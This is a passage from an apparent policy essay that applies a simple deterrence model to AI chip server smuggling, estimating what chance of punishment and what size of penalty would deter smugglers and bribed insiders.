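A harder problem for Commerce is collecting the fine. If a small trader in Malaysia has no American assets, its employees would have little prospect of a reward. The bill would probably work best against server manufacturers and large distributors, which do business in the United States and can pay.

### When crime stops paying

A simple model shows how likely punishment must be before smuggling becomes a bad bet. Let *p* be the chance of being caught and punished, *L* the loss if that happens, and *G* the gain if it doesn't. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will be deterred if:

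*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*

Rearranging gives the minimum chance of punishment:

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Here, *G* is the $21.2 million that Flying Tiger's owner and its general manager, Chen, allegedly made from 74 servers. No court has confirmed this figure, so the results are only illustrative.

| Loss if caught (*L*) | Chance of punishment needed (*p*) |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 80.9% |
| $20 million | 51.5% |
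| $50 million | 29.8% |
| $100 million | 17.5% |
| $250 million | 7.8% |

If a quarter of smugglers were punished, which is an optimistic reading of Epoch AI's assumed detection rate, the loss from punishment would have to exceed three times the gain, or about $64 million, to deter smuggling. Prosecutors want three years in prison for Chen. If he had kept the whole profit, he would have to dread each of those years as much as losing $21 million for that sentence to have deterred him. A large fine would not make up the difference if the company could not pay it.

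Insiders may be easier to deter, because the known payments to them were much smaller. If losing a career and going to prison were as bad for a sales manager as losing $1 million, an $84,000 bonus would not be worth the risk once the chance of punishment passed 7.7 per cent.

However, the buyer can offer more. At a 25 per cent chance of punishment, about $333,000 would be enough to tempt the same manager, which is only 1.6 per cent of Flying Tiger's alleged profit. At a 50 per cent chance, the buyer would have to offer $1 million. If the scheme needed five such people, the buyer would pay $5 million at that rate, nearly a quarter of the profit, and any of the five might report the others. Adding independent approvals therefore makes smuggling more expensive, even if every approver can be bribed.

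In the model, people calculate risk more accurately than they do in reality. Smugglers respond to the risk they perceive, and one who has already moved ten shipments undetected may think it is close to zero. But the risk accumulates across shipments, so with a 10 per cent chance of detection each time, someone who sends ten has a 65 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

The model doesn't apply to some insiders. An agent whom a foreign state has placed in a company may care little about money and expect to be taken home before an arrest. A clerk who is fooled by a forged lease isn't weighing any risk, so a longer prison sentence won't change what she does, but calling the landlord to check the lease might.
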